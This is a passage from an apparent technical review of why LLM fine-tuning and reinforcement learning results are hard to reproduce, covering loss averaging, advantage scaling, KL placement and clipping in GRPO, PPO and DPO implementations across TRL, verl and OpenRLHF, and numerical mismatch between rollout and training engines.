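- the number format of the weights, any 32-bit master copy, the quantisation method, and the rank, scale and target layers of LoRA;
- the versions of the training libraries and kernels, and whether the optimiser uses offloading.

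Much of this list becomes easy to check if the team also publishes one batch as token IDs and labels, along with the model's loss and gradient norm on that batch before training. A second team can then run the batch through its own backend and compare the results before it starts training. A masked end-of-text token would be visible in the labels, and taking a mean of means would change the loss. The DeepSpeed bug would not have changed this initial loss, but Limozin and colleagues found that it made the gradient norm much too low.

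## Preference and reinforcement learning objectives that share a name but differ in code

SFT trains on existing text, so two teams can compare their code on one published batch. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the training text, and the code uses one score for a whole response to raise or lower the probability of each token in it. This calculation involves a series of averages, divisions and limits. Papers usually give the algorithm's name and a few coefficients, but PPO, GRPO and DPO each have many implementations that share a main idea and handle those steps differently.

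### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation experiment

When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR experiment, they wrote down more than 20 implementation details. OpenAI had released code and a trained model, but the team still had to guess at some steps. For example, OpenAI's PPO runs used a million episodes, far more than the number of posts in the dataset, so the team assumed that OpenAI had reshuffled the posts and gone through them more than eight times.

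At each token, PPO's value model predicts how much reward is still to come. Huang and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights, as OpenAI had done, because this gives the policy better gradients early in training. Another team might start from the SFT weights with a random output layer and still call its method PPO.

Only the score at the end-of-text token counts, so a summary without that token has no meaningful score. The code therefore samples exactly 53 tokens, cuts the response at the first end-of-text token, and assigns a fixed reward of −1 if it finds none. The team inferred this rule from OpenAI's older work and from the released model, whose summaries always ended within the token limit.

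Whether −1 works as a penalty depends on what finished summaries score, and the pairwise loss leaves that level open. The spread across the four seeds at each model size shows how much it can move:

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 2.114 ± 0.939 |
| 2.8B | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.925 ± 2.386 |
| 6.9B | 0.689 ± 0.004 | 4.783 ± 1.545 |

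Reward models trained with different seeds have nearly the same accuracy but different mean rewards. A 2.8B reward model one standard deviation below the average would have a mean of about −1.5, so an unfinished summary, which gets a fixed −1, would score higher than a typical finished one. Huang and colleagues add a constant to each reward model's output so that the human-written summaries average zero, which gives the −1 a common reference point. Even then, a finished summary can score below −1. In two examples they print, the 6.9B reward model gives −3.4 and −4.0 to finished summaries by the 1B SFT model. The trained policies did learn to end their summaries, so the rule worked well enough here, but another team that copies the −1 would also have to copy the normalisation. Scale matters in the same way when a toolkit adds several rewards together.

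Another detail, which the team calls optional, is reward whitening. Each token has a reward $r_t$, which consists of the KL penalty for that token plus, at the end, the reward model's score. Whitening replaces it with

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in the mini-batch. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons. Part of the reason may be in the formula. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 on the last and 0 on the others. Then $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ about 0.54, so the 3 becomes about 5.5 and each 0 becomes about −0.09. Every additional token now has a small cost that the original rewards did not contain.

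At equal length, summaries from the two versions did about equally well. The judge, GPT-3.5, favoured longer PPO summaries, either because it is biased towards length or because the longer summaries were better. One optional line of code therefore changed the headline win rate largely by changing the length of the summaries. PPO still beat SFT at every length, so length does not explain all of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

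In two of the 1B runs, KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for the best 6.9B model. Some of their output was long strings of words without spaces. Both runs still improved on the training objective, because the reward model's scores rose by more than the KL penalties, which were about 2.5 and 4.25 with $\beta = 0.05$.

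The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of preference pairs, whereas the 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed on 73 and 77 per cent. A policy optimised hard against the weak 1B model could easily produce text that GPT-3.5 dislikes, but this does not explain why only two of the four seeds failed under identical code and settings. A team that ran only one 1B seed could have published either outcome as the result of the method.

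### How much each token counts in GRPO

GRPO has no value model to initialise, but its code still has to average the loss over responses of different lengths. Take a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400, and give them advantages of +1 and −1. Implementations differ in how much weight they give each token:

| Averaging rule | Each token of the correct response | Each token of the wrong response |
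|---|---|---|
| Mean within each response, then over responses | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Constant divisor (here 1,000 per response) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The per-response mean gives the two responses equal weight and divides each one's share among its tokens, so each token gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/100 in the 100-token correct response and 1/2 × 1/400 in the 400-token wrong one. SWIFT's *Loss Types*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning library whose reinforcement learning trainers build on TRL, calls this the standard GRPO loss. Under this rule, longer wrong responses are penalized less per token, and short correct responses are reinforced most strongly.

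Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the paper that introduced the variant claims that GRPO's original calculation makes responses artificially long, especially wrong ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant to avoid this.

Averaging over all tokens also gives every token in a batch the same weight, but that weight depends on the total number of tokens in the batch. If a third response of 2,000 tokens joins the two above, every token's weight falls from 0.002 to 0.0004. With a constant divisor of 1,000 per response, the third response still changes the number of responses, but its length doesn't affect the weights of tokens in the other two.

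In verl's source code, the Dr. GRPO mode divides by the width of the block of response tokens unless the user supplies a number, so the supposed constant can vary. The developers recommend supplying a number to keep the scale the same throughout training.

Gradient accumulation can also undo the choice of averaging rule. Next to a TRL configuration that uses token averaging, Hugging Face warns that the total counts only the tokens in each batch, not those in the whole accumulated batch. If each of the two responses above is in its own micro-batch, the result is the same mean of means as in SFT, with weights of 0.005 and 0.00125, even though the configuration specifies a token mean. verl's loss function accepts a token count for the whole global batch so that the result does not depend on how the code splits the batch.

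### Scaling the advantage

Take again the four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. All versions of GRPO that compare responses within a group start by subtracting the mean of 0.25. What they do next changes the advantage of the correct response:

| Rule | Advantage of the correct response |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.75 |
| Division by the sample standard deviation (0.5) | 1.5 |
| Division by the population standard deviation (0.433) | 1.73 |

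For a group of four, the sample standard deviation divides the sum of squared differences by 3, and the population standard deviation divides it by 4. verl's GRPO code uses the sample version, while the whitening code of Huang and colleagues uses the population version. The population version is 13 per cent smaller for groups of four and about 3 per cent smaller for groups of 16. If every group has the same size, the two versions differ by a constant factor, which an Adam-type optimiser largely cancels.

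Whether the code divides advantages by the group's standard deviation at all matters more, because that deviation differs between prompts. In a group of eight responses, a single correct response has an unscaled advantage of 0.875, while if four are correct, each of those four has 0.5. Dividing by the population standard deviation turns these into 2.65 and 1. Scaling therefore gives rare successes on hard prompts, and rare failures on easy ones, more influence relative to responses on prompts that the model gets right half the time. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* notes that Dr. GRPO recommends no scaling because of this effect, which it calls difficulty bias.

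Some code also computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the whole batch. Suppose a batch has an easy prompt with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a hard one with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Normalizing within each prompt's group gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.58 on the easy prompt and 1.73 on the hard one. Normalizing over the batch gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so answers are no longer compared only with other attempts at the same prompt.

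inclusionAI's *grpo series*, part of the documentation for the AReaL framework, includes a table whose "GRPO" row lists a batch-level mean and standard deviation, with a note that this reflects the original DeepSeekMath formulation. The original method uses the mean and standard deviation of each group, so the row doesn't match it unless a separate setting normalises rewards by group beforehand. A reader who implemented GRPO from this table alone would write a different algorithm.

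Libraries also differ in how they handle failed reward functions. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that the Verifiers library turns an exception in the reward code into a reward of zero, while TRL's GRPO code marks a missing reward as not a number (NaN) before it computes advantages. If the reward function crashed on the fourth response in the first example, a reward of zero would give the correct response an unscaled advantage of 0.75 and train the model away from the fourth response, which may also have been correct. Leaving the fourth response out of the mean would give the correct response an advantage of 0.67 without training the model away from the fourth.

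### The KL penalty and where the code puts it

The KL term in the objective is an average over many responses, and the code has to estimate it from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Two common estimators for a single token are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to that token. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, $k_1$ is 0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.19. If the two are swapped, $k_1$ is −0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.31. Both have the same average over tokens that the policy samples, but $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. Toolkits often call $k_3$ the low-variance estimator.

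The estimated KL penalty can go into the reward or into the loss. SWIFT's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, which documents a relative of GRPO, describes a setting that chooses between them and labels the loss version "GRPO style". The TL;DR experiment includes the penalty in the reward.

These placements are not interchangeable. A penalty in the reward changes the advantage, and the code does not differentiate through it. A penalty in the loss changes the weights through its own gradient. For $k_1$, that gradient is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A loss with $k_1$ in it can therefore log the correct divergence while exerting no systematic pull towards the reference policy. For $k_3$, the gradient is

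$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$$

and its average does pull the policy back. But it is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, and not of the one in the stated objective. The two are nearly equal while the policies are close and come apart as training continues.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven open-source training frameworks, traces changes to the KL gradient in one of them, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. In June 2025, a developer added a corrected gradient as an optional setting, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a fix to the KL code applied the corrected gradient to every run with a KL penalty. NeMo-RL runs from before and after that fix can therefore have the same configuration but optimise different objectives, though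 the developer's experiments suggest that the effect is often small.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward can also make GRPO produce a sizeable update from KL differences alone. verl's GRPO code adds up the token rewards in each response before it compares responses within the group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, each with a reward of 1, and their total KL penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The rewards become 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, and dividing their differences from the mean by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of about ±0.87. Without the penalty, all four advantages would have been zero.

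### Clipping

The clip range is one of the few settings that papers report, often as 0.2. Its effect depends on how many updates the code makes from each batch of rollouts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an older version of the TRL documentation, notes that with one update per batch the clipped objective reduces to the unclipped one, because the probability ratio is still 1. This assumes that the sampling and training programs assign the same probabilities.

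In the standard PPO objective, the clip doesn't limit a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen. If its probability ratio reaches 10, its advantage is multiplied by 10. verl's clipping function caps this multiplier, by default at 3, which is called dual clip. The same token's advantage is then multiplied by 3, and the token no longer has a gradient. Pan finds dual clip in every framework in the study except TRL. "PPO clipping with 0.2" can therefore refer to either of two rules, which differ only when a token with a negative advantage has a ratio above the cap.

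Other variants move the upper limit. With a range of 0.2, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, so rare tokens gain little probability from each batch. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This change, called clip-higher, is meant to keep the policy's choices from narrowing too early.

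GSPO, another variant, clips one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Hugging Face gives limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. Copying 0.2 from a GRPO configuration would effectively disable clipping, because the probability of a 100-token response could grow by a factor of about 80 million before the ratio reached 1.2. With a limit of 1.0004, it can grow by about 4 per cent.

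In the same GSPO recipe, Hugging Face sets the KL coefficient to zero and cites a comment in a verl code review as the source. A team working only from the GSPO paper and TRL's general documentation might never find that comment.

### Current defaults in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF

A user who selects GRPO and changes nothing gets the defaults below. TRL's values come from Hugging Face and from *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the TRL documentation. verl's values come from its code and, for the KL settings, from nano-verl's *Config Explanation*, which closely follows verl's configuration.

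| Step | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaging | over all tokens | over all tokens |
| Advantage scaling | standard deviation of the group | sample standard deviation of the group |
| Clip range | 0.2 on both sides | 0.2 on both sides, with dual clip at 3 |
| KL penalty | off; in the loss if the user turns it on | in the reward or the loss; the GRPO settings use the low-variance estimator with coefficient 0.001 |

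Both defaults differ from GRPO as DeepSeekMath defined it because they have dropped the per-response mean. TRL's default also omits the KL penalty, so it doesn't need to load a reference model. Older TRL documentation described the original version, with the per-response mean and a low-variance KL term in the loss. According to Pan, token averaging became the default in August 2025. The description "GRPO in TRL with default settings" therefore fits at least two algorithms, and readers need the version number to know which one was used.

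For OpenRLHF, Pan records the names of the available options but not their default values. OpenRLHF has separate lower and upper clip limits, GSPO, and versions of GRPO with and without the standard deviation. A third-party guide, *Algorithm Comparison*, lists six advantage estimators that users select by name, with GRPO's listed as "group_norm" rather than "grpo".

The name Dr. GRPO causes more trouble, because it refers to different changes in different toolkits:

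- In TRL, the loss type "dr_grpo" divides by the maximum response length. A separate setting controls the standard deviation, and its default is to scale.
- In OpenRLHF, according to *Algorithm Comparison*, the estimator "dr_grpo" is GRPO without the standard deviation.
- In verl, users change three settings, which select the constant divisor, switch off the standard deviation and switch off the KL loss.

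A TRL user who sets only the Dr. GRPO option could therefore get the new divisor with the old scaling, while an OpenRLHF user who does the same could get the new scaling with whatever divisor the rest of the code applies. Both users could report in good faith that they used Dr. GRPO.

DAPO has the same problem, because TRL's default loss type is called "dapo" but sets only the token averaging. To reproduce the paper's setup, Hugging Face adds several more settings, including a limit of 20,480 tokens per response and a penalty for responses that come close to it. Even these may not be enough, because Pan finds that TRL is the only framework in the study without an option for DAPO's dynamic sampling.

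### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO show about individual changes

Dr. GRPO's best-known result is a score of 43.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, equivalent to 13 of 30 problems, with a 7-billion-parameter base model. *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, from inclusionAI, cites this as state of the art for a simple recipe. The score reflects the whole recipe, including the base model and its data, so it doesn't show how much the new divisor contributed.

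Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO changes at least two things, because Dr. GRPO removes both the length division and the standard deviation. The comparison changes more in verl, where the default already averages over all tokens. A user who follows the three-setting instructions therefore moves to a constant divisor from a token mean, not from the per-response mean that the Dr. GRPO paper criticises. Either result would be weak evidence about the original length bias.

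The argument about length is convincing without a benchmark score, because it follows from the formula that wrong tokens in long responses get a smaller push. How much this lengthens responses in practice has to be measured, and probably depends on how often the model is wrong and how much its response lengths vary.

DAPO combines several changes to GRPO. SWIFT's *DAPO* describes token averaging to counter length bias, a filter for responses that hit the length limit, whose rewards DAPO treats as noisy, and dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses all get the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. DAPO also uses clip-higher and removes the KL penalty. Comparing full DAPO with plain GRPO shows that the combination works in that setting, but not which change is responsible. Adding the changes one at a time, as the DAPO paper does, narrows this down, although each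 gain depends on the changes already in place.

Dynamic sampling also makes a fair comparison harder. If half of all prompts produce identical rewards, the code must sample about twice as many responses to fill a batch. Runs with and without dynamic sampling can then have the same number of updates but differ in how much text the policy generated and how many useful groups each update contained. A comparison at equal compute could show a smaller advantage.

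According to Hugging Face's summary, a later paper, *Tricks or Traps?*, found that combining scaling by the standard deviation of the whole batch with averaging over all tokens gave a consistent gain over both GRPO and DAPO. Dr. GRPO advises against any scaling. Each result can be correct for its own models and data, but they can't all identify the best default. Reproducing one of them in another toolkit also requires using the settings that the paper held fixed.

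### DPO and its variants

DPO has no rollouts, groups or clipping, so implementations have fewer places to differ, but they can still combine token log-probabilities differently. The DPO loss sums them over the whole response, and a variant can use the mean. If each token's log-ratio against the reference is 0.01, a 100-token response has a total of 1 and a 400-token response a total of 4, while both have a mean of 0.01. With $\beta = 0.05$, the sums contribute 0.05 and 0.2 to the comparison, and the means contribute 0.0005 each. At these lengths, a value of $\beta$ copied from one version to the other would be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Other objectives in the family change more than the averaging. ORPO, for example, drops the reference policy.

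DPO's log-ratio can also serve as a reward score, so it can be compared directly with a reward model. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models on the same preference triples, in the same order and with the same values for shared hyperparameters. The DPO score predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the reward model did at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. This is good evidence that DPO and reward modeling are not equivalent in practice, although their loss formulas look almost the same.

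The team suspects several causes. The reward model's loss acts only on the output at the end-of-text token, where one linear layer can change the score a lot. DPO's loss acts on every token, so the model has to shift many probabilities to achieve the same change. DPO also has the coefficient $\beta$, which the team set to 0.05 to match PPO. Without runs at other values, it is unclear whether that choice explains part of the gap.

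### How published methods enter framework code

For most users, a method is whatever their framework implements under that name. Pan measured how methods get into these frameworks. Pan started with 139,135 computer science papers from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentions both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 propose a general training method. Pan then searched the commit histories of verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL for implementations of these methods.

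Only 37 of the 1,598 methods, or 2.3 per cent, were added to at least one framework, and seven were added to three or more. Frameworks added five to seven methods from each quarterly cohort within 180 days, even as the cohorts grew from 72 papers to 386. Maintainers rarely refused a method in public, since for 96 per cent of the methods that no framework included, Pan found no issue, discussion or proposed code change that cited the paper. Anyone who wants to reproduce one of these methods has to use the authors' code, if they released it, or write a new version.

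In a comparison of 31 included and 150 other methods from 2025, the same share of each group (44 per cent) had released training code with the first version of the paper. The included papers more often trained models with at least 30 billion parameters (41 against 10 per cent) and more often changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in an existing loss (29 against 9 per cent). Such small changes are easy to offer as a configuration field, which may be why they are more common among the included methods, but the data can't separate this explanation from the effect of their teams' resources.

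When a framework did add a method, it usually did so quickly, with a median of 30 days after the paper's first version. GSPO reached TRL in three days. Pan found a pull request (a proposed code change that others can review) for 94 of the additions, and the paper's authors made a commit in only 21 of them. Most implementations therefore reflect someone else's interpretation of the paper, sometimes of a first version that the authors later revised.

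Pan also read the review discussions for the 88 pull requests behind those additions. Someone other than the proposer raised a concern in 60 of them:

| What the discussion contained | Merged pull requests (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Concern about design or interface | 50 |
| Concern about tests or documentation | 39 |
| Concern about evidence | 18 |
| Request for training results | 17 |
| Training results | 26 |
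| A concern still open at the merge | 41 |

In 62 of the 88 cases, the discussion included no training results. Reviewers seem mostly to have checked whether the code fitted the framework, not whether it reproduced the paper. NeMo-RL's reviewers, however, asked for results in eight of their 13 cases. Some developers may have run experiments that they did not post, but a method's presence in a framework is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced its published gains with that code.

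The code also keeps changing after a framework adds a method. Pan counted 426 times that one of the seven frameworks added an option, removed one, or changed a default. NeMo-RL withdrew its first GSPO code after a day and restored it four days later with corrected tests. TRL has removed three experimental trainers, so configurations that depend on them no longer run on the current version.

Pan classified papers by title and abstract, although a manual check of 200 papers agreed with the labels in 188 cases. Only one reader coded the review discussions. The study could not see private chats, and some frameworks publish much of their code in bulk without pull requests. The search can miss an implementation under an unfamiliar name, so 37 is a minimum. Including a method does not show how many people use it.

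The biggest gap for reproducibility is that Pan did not run the implementations against one another. The study matches option names to a catalogue of methods, so clip-higher counts as one method whether it is called "clip_ratio_high", as in verl, or "epsilon_high", as in TRL. This works for a single number with the same meaning everywhere, but less well for Dr. GRPO. The catalogue lists that method in six frameworks, including TRL and OpenRLHF, whose options of that name change different parts of the calculation.

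## Numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains

Most frameworks generate responses with a rollout engine such as vLLM or SGLang and compute gradients with a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with identical weights, the two engines compute slightly different probabilities for the same response, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch. Because the GRPO formula uses these probabilities, two teams can use the same formula and the same version of the same framework and still get different training runs.

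### Why the order of additions matters

As with fused kernels in SFT, the order of additions can change the result because the computer rounds each sum to a fixed number of significant digits. With three significant digits, adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because 1,234 rounds to 1,230 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a script that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

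Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of 4,096 products, and the kernel's design determines how the GPU groups them. Each GPU core can compute whole sums when the batch contains many requests. With few requests, this would leave many cores unused, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add their partial results. In the example above, one core adding from left to right gets 1,230, while two cores get 1,240 if one holds the 1,230 and the other adds the 4s.

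GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which can change a shared total if each core adds its result as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add. This is a common explanation for varying outputs, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass, which computes the probabilities, normally contains no atomic adds. The backward pass of attention, which computes gradients, often does contain them, so gradients can vary between reruns even when the probabilities don't.

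### Deterministic and batch-invariant kernels

A deterministic kernel returns the same bits whenever it receives the same input. A batch-invariant kernel returns the same bits for a request no matter which other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab shows the difference with a matrix multiplication that gives identical results when repeated 1,000 times, so the kernel is deterministic. But it is not batch-invariant, because values in the first row of the result change by up to 1,669 depending on whether the GPU computes that row alone or with 2,047 others. The test uses large numbers that nearly cancel, which makes the effect far bigger than in a real model.

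The batch on a server changes as other users send requests, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers even if every kernel is deterministic and the model always picks the most probable token. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 distinct answers with standard kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server's load changed SGLang's answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

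Thinking Machines Lab makes a model batch-invariant by fixing the grouping of sums in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Xin and colleagues found that this may not be enough, because an engine also switches between kernels, and between settings of one kernel, depending on batch size. Two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently. If a higher load makes the engine switch from one to the other, a request's result changes.

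In reinforcement learning, the two engines can also group the sums in attention differently. The rollout engine processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates the response one token at a time, while the training engine processes prompt and response together. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 50, the rollout engine can group the sums as 100 followed by 50, and the training engine as a single block of 150.

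### How one set of weights becomes two policies

The rollout and training engines usually don't share kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, who developed kernels that give consistent results across different numbers of GPUs, cite vLLM's fused normalisation kernel as an example. Some teams also run the rollout engine with 8-bit weights and the training engine with 16-bit ones.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are especially sensitive to these differences. A small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can change which of them processes the token, which has a much larger effect than the rounding error itself. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of two engines under identical weights. For a dense model, the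 differences stayed close to zero. For an MoE model, most were also small, but a minority were very large, and these became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

For a sampled token $y_t$, the log-probability gap is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with both probabilities computed from the weights that generated the response. If the training engine gives the token 0.45 and the rollout engine gives it 0.50, the gap is −0.105. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that the average size of the gap was small in a run with Qwen3-1.7B, but that it came close to 1 for some tokens, which means that the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In another example, the rollout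 engine continued "The problem states" with "that". The training engine, with the same weights, gave a probability of 56 per cent to a colon followed by a blank line.

These differences matter because the policy gradient assumes that the policy being trained also generated the samples. Training is on-policy when this holds and off-policy when the samples come from another policy. Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, are possible, and that the training engine gives each a probability of 0.5 while the rollout engine gives A 0.6. Every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each sampled A pushes the model's logit for A up by 0.5, and each sampled B pushes it down by 0.5. If the samples follow the training engine's probabilities, the pushes cancel on average. If they follow the rollout engine's, the average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the policy moves towards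 A even though both tokens get the same reward.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this unearned push "drift". Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, removes drift in the toy case but not in general, because the same mean applies to the whole prompt, while the expected advantage can change during a response. It can be well above zero if the reasoning is on track, or below zero after an error. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains that drift pulls the training engine's probabilities towards those of the rollout engine where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes them further away where it is negative.

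Some gaps that look numerical come from bookkeeping errors, which better kernels cannot fix. Li and colleagues list several such errors. If the rollout engine samples only from the most probable tokens but reports probabilities over the full vocabulary, the reported probability is wrong for every token. If the framework passes the response to the trainer as text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from those the model produced.

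### Recomputing old probabilities or taking them from the rollout engine

PPO and GRPO divide a token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. A framework can recompute that old probability by running the responses through the training engine before the first update. It can also use the value the rollout engine recorded, an option Zhong and colleagues call bypass.

With recomputation, both numbers in the ratio come from the same engine, so the ratio starts at 1 and changes only when the weights change. Clipping then works as intended, but neither the ratio nor the rest of the objective corrects for the fact that a different engine chose the tokens. Recomputation also needs another forward pass. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this pass accounts for about 25 per cent of training time, assuming that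 a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

With bypass, the ratio uses the probability with which the token was sampled, but it doesn't start at 1. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a deviation of 0.05 takes up a quarter of the usual clip range of 0.2. A token with a log-probability gap of 0.3 starts at a ratio of 1.35. If its advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient before any weight has changed.

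### The VeXact experiments

A run can collapse because of a poor learning rate, a faulty reward or many other causes, so it is hard to tell how much harm the mismatch does alone. To find out, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a rollout engine for verl whose log-probabilities match those of FSDP bit for bit. VeXact and FSDP use the same Hugging Face model code with the same deterministic, batch-invariant kernels, and VeXact doesn't split the sums in attention. Replacing vLLM with VeXact therefore removes the mismatch without changing the training method.

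The first comparison used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no probability ratio to clip. The team trained the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with 512 responses per batch and up to 20,480 tokens per response, and validated it on the AIME 2024 competition. With vLLM, the model improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The dense model Qwen3-1.7B was also more stable with VeXact.

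The MoE comparison ran on 64 GPUs and appears to use one seed per engine. The gap is large, but Huang and colleagues saw with their 1B models that the seed alone can determine whether a run collapses. The second set of experiments strengthens the case that mismatch caused the collapse. These experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and included two further seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, and VeXact remained stable throughout.

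In the main GRPO experiment, the training reward with VeXact stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell under both ways of obtaining the old probabilities. When they were recomputed, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

The estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies, which many teams monitor, was also an unreliable warning sign. With recomputation, this estimate stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The estimate compares the training engine with itself, so it can't detect differences from the rollout engine. Zhong and colleagues compared the loss computed with each engine's old probabilities and found a bias that depended on the sign of the advantage and was larger for tokens with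 negative advantages. Unlike random noise, such a bias can build up from one update to the next.

For bypass, they suspected that updates improved the probabilities in the training engine without having the same effect in the rollout engine. To test this, they took tokens from the first ten steps of a GSM8K run and recomputed their log-probabilities after the update. With vLLM, 17.3 per cent had moved against their advantage, meaning that a token the update should have made more likely became less likely, or the reverse, compared with none with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because all tokens' probabilities depend on the same weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's even with exact arithmetic. The paper describes the test only briefly, and the 17.3 per cent figure is more useful as evidence that the engines differ than as an estimate of how much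 learning is lost to the mismatch.

Xin and colleagues found the same pattern with different software. In their BF16 GRPO experiment, the run with a standard engine collapsed, while the run with matching kernels remained stable. All of these studies used mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence of how often the mismatch ruins training on other tasks.

### Higher precision with FP16

Qi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the number format. BF16, the usual choice for training, and the older FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16's rounding errors near 1 are eight times smaller. When both engines make smaller rounding errors, adding numbers in different orders changes their results less.

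FP16 has a much narrower range. It cannot represent numbers above about 66,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training code therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. PyTorch, Megatron and DeepSpeed already support this technique, called loss scaling, so switching formats takes only a few lines of code. However, computers that train together have to check for overflow and agree on the factor before each update.

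In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training was more stable and reached higher rewards in FP16 than in BF16. They found this with several algorithms and model families, including an MoE model, and in two frameworks. The benefit seems to come from training, since the format made little difference to a finished model's scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 22.6 per cent on AIME 2024 in BF16, 20.1 in FP16 and 22.3 in 32-bit arithmetic, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

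Yu and colleagues found almost no benefit from FP16. They trained three MoE models on GSM8K with three seeds each, and FP16 raised the average on five benchmarks by 0.03 to 0.27 points, less than the spread between seeds. Greater precision reduces the chance that the engines select different experts, but it can't eliminate it. The uncorrected runs also did not collapse, so FP16 had less room to improve on them. FP16 is easy to test, but the claim that it "effectively eliminates" the mismatch is too strong for MoE models.

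### Correcting the gradient afterwards

A framework can also accept the mismatch and change the update. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = e^{\delta_t}$$

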